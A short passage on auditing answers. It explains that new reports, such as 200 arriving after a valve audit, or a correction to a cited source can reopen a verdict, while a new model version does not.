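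New documents can affect an answer that has already passed, but a new model version doesn't, because it leaves the text and its sources unchanged. If 200 reports arrive after the valve audit, the auditor should search them for V-type valves, check whether any bears on the 12 decisive claims, and reopen the verdict if one does. If someone corrects or withdraws a report that the answer cites, the auditor also has to recheck every claim that depends on it.
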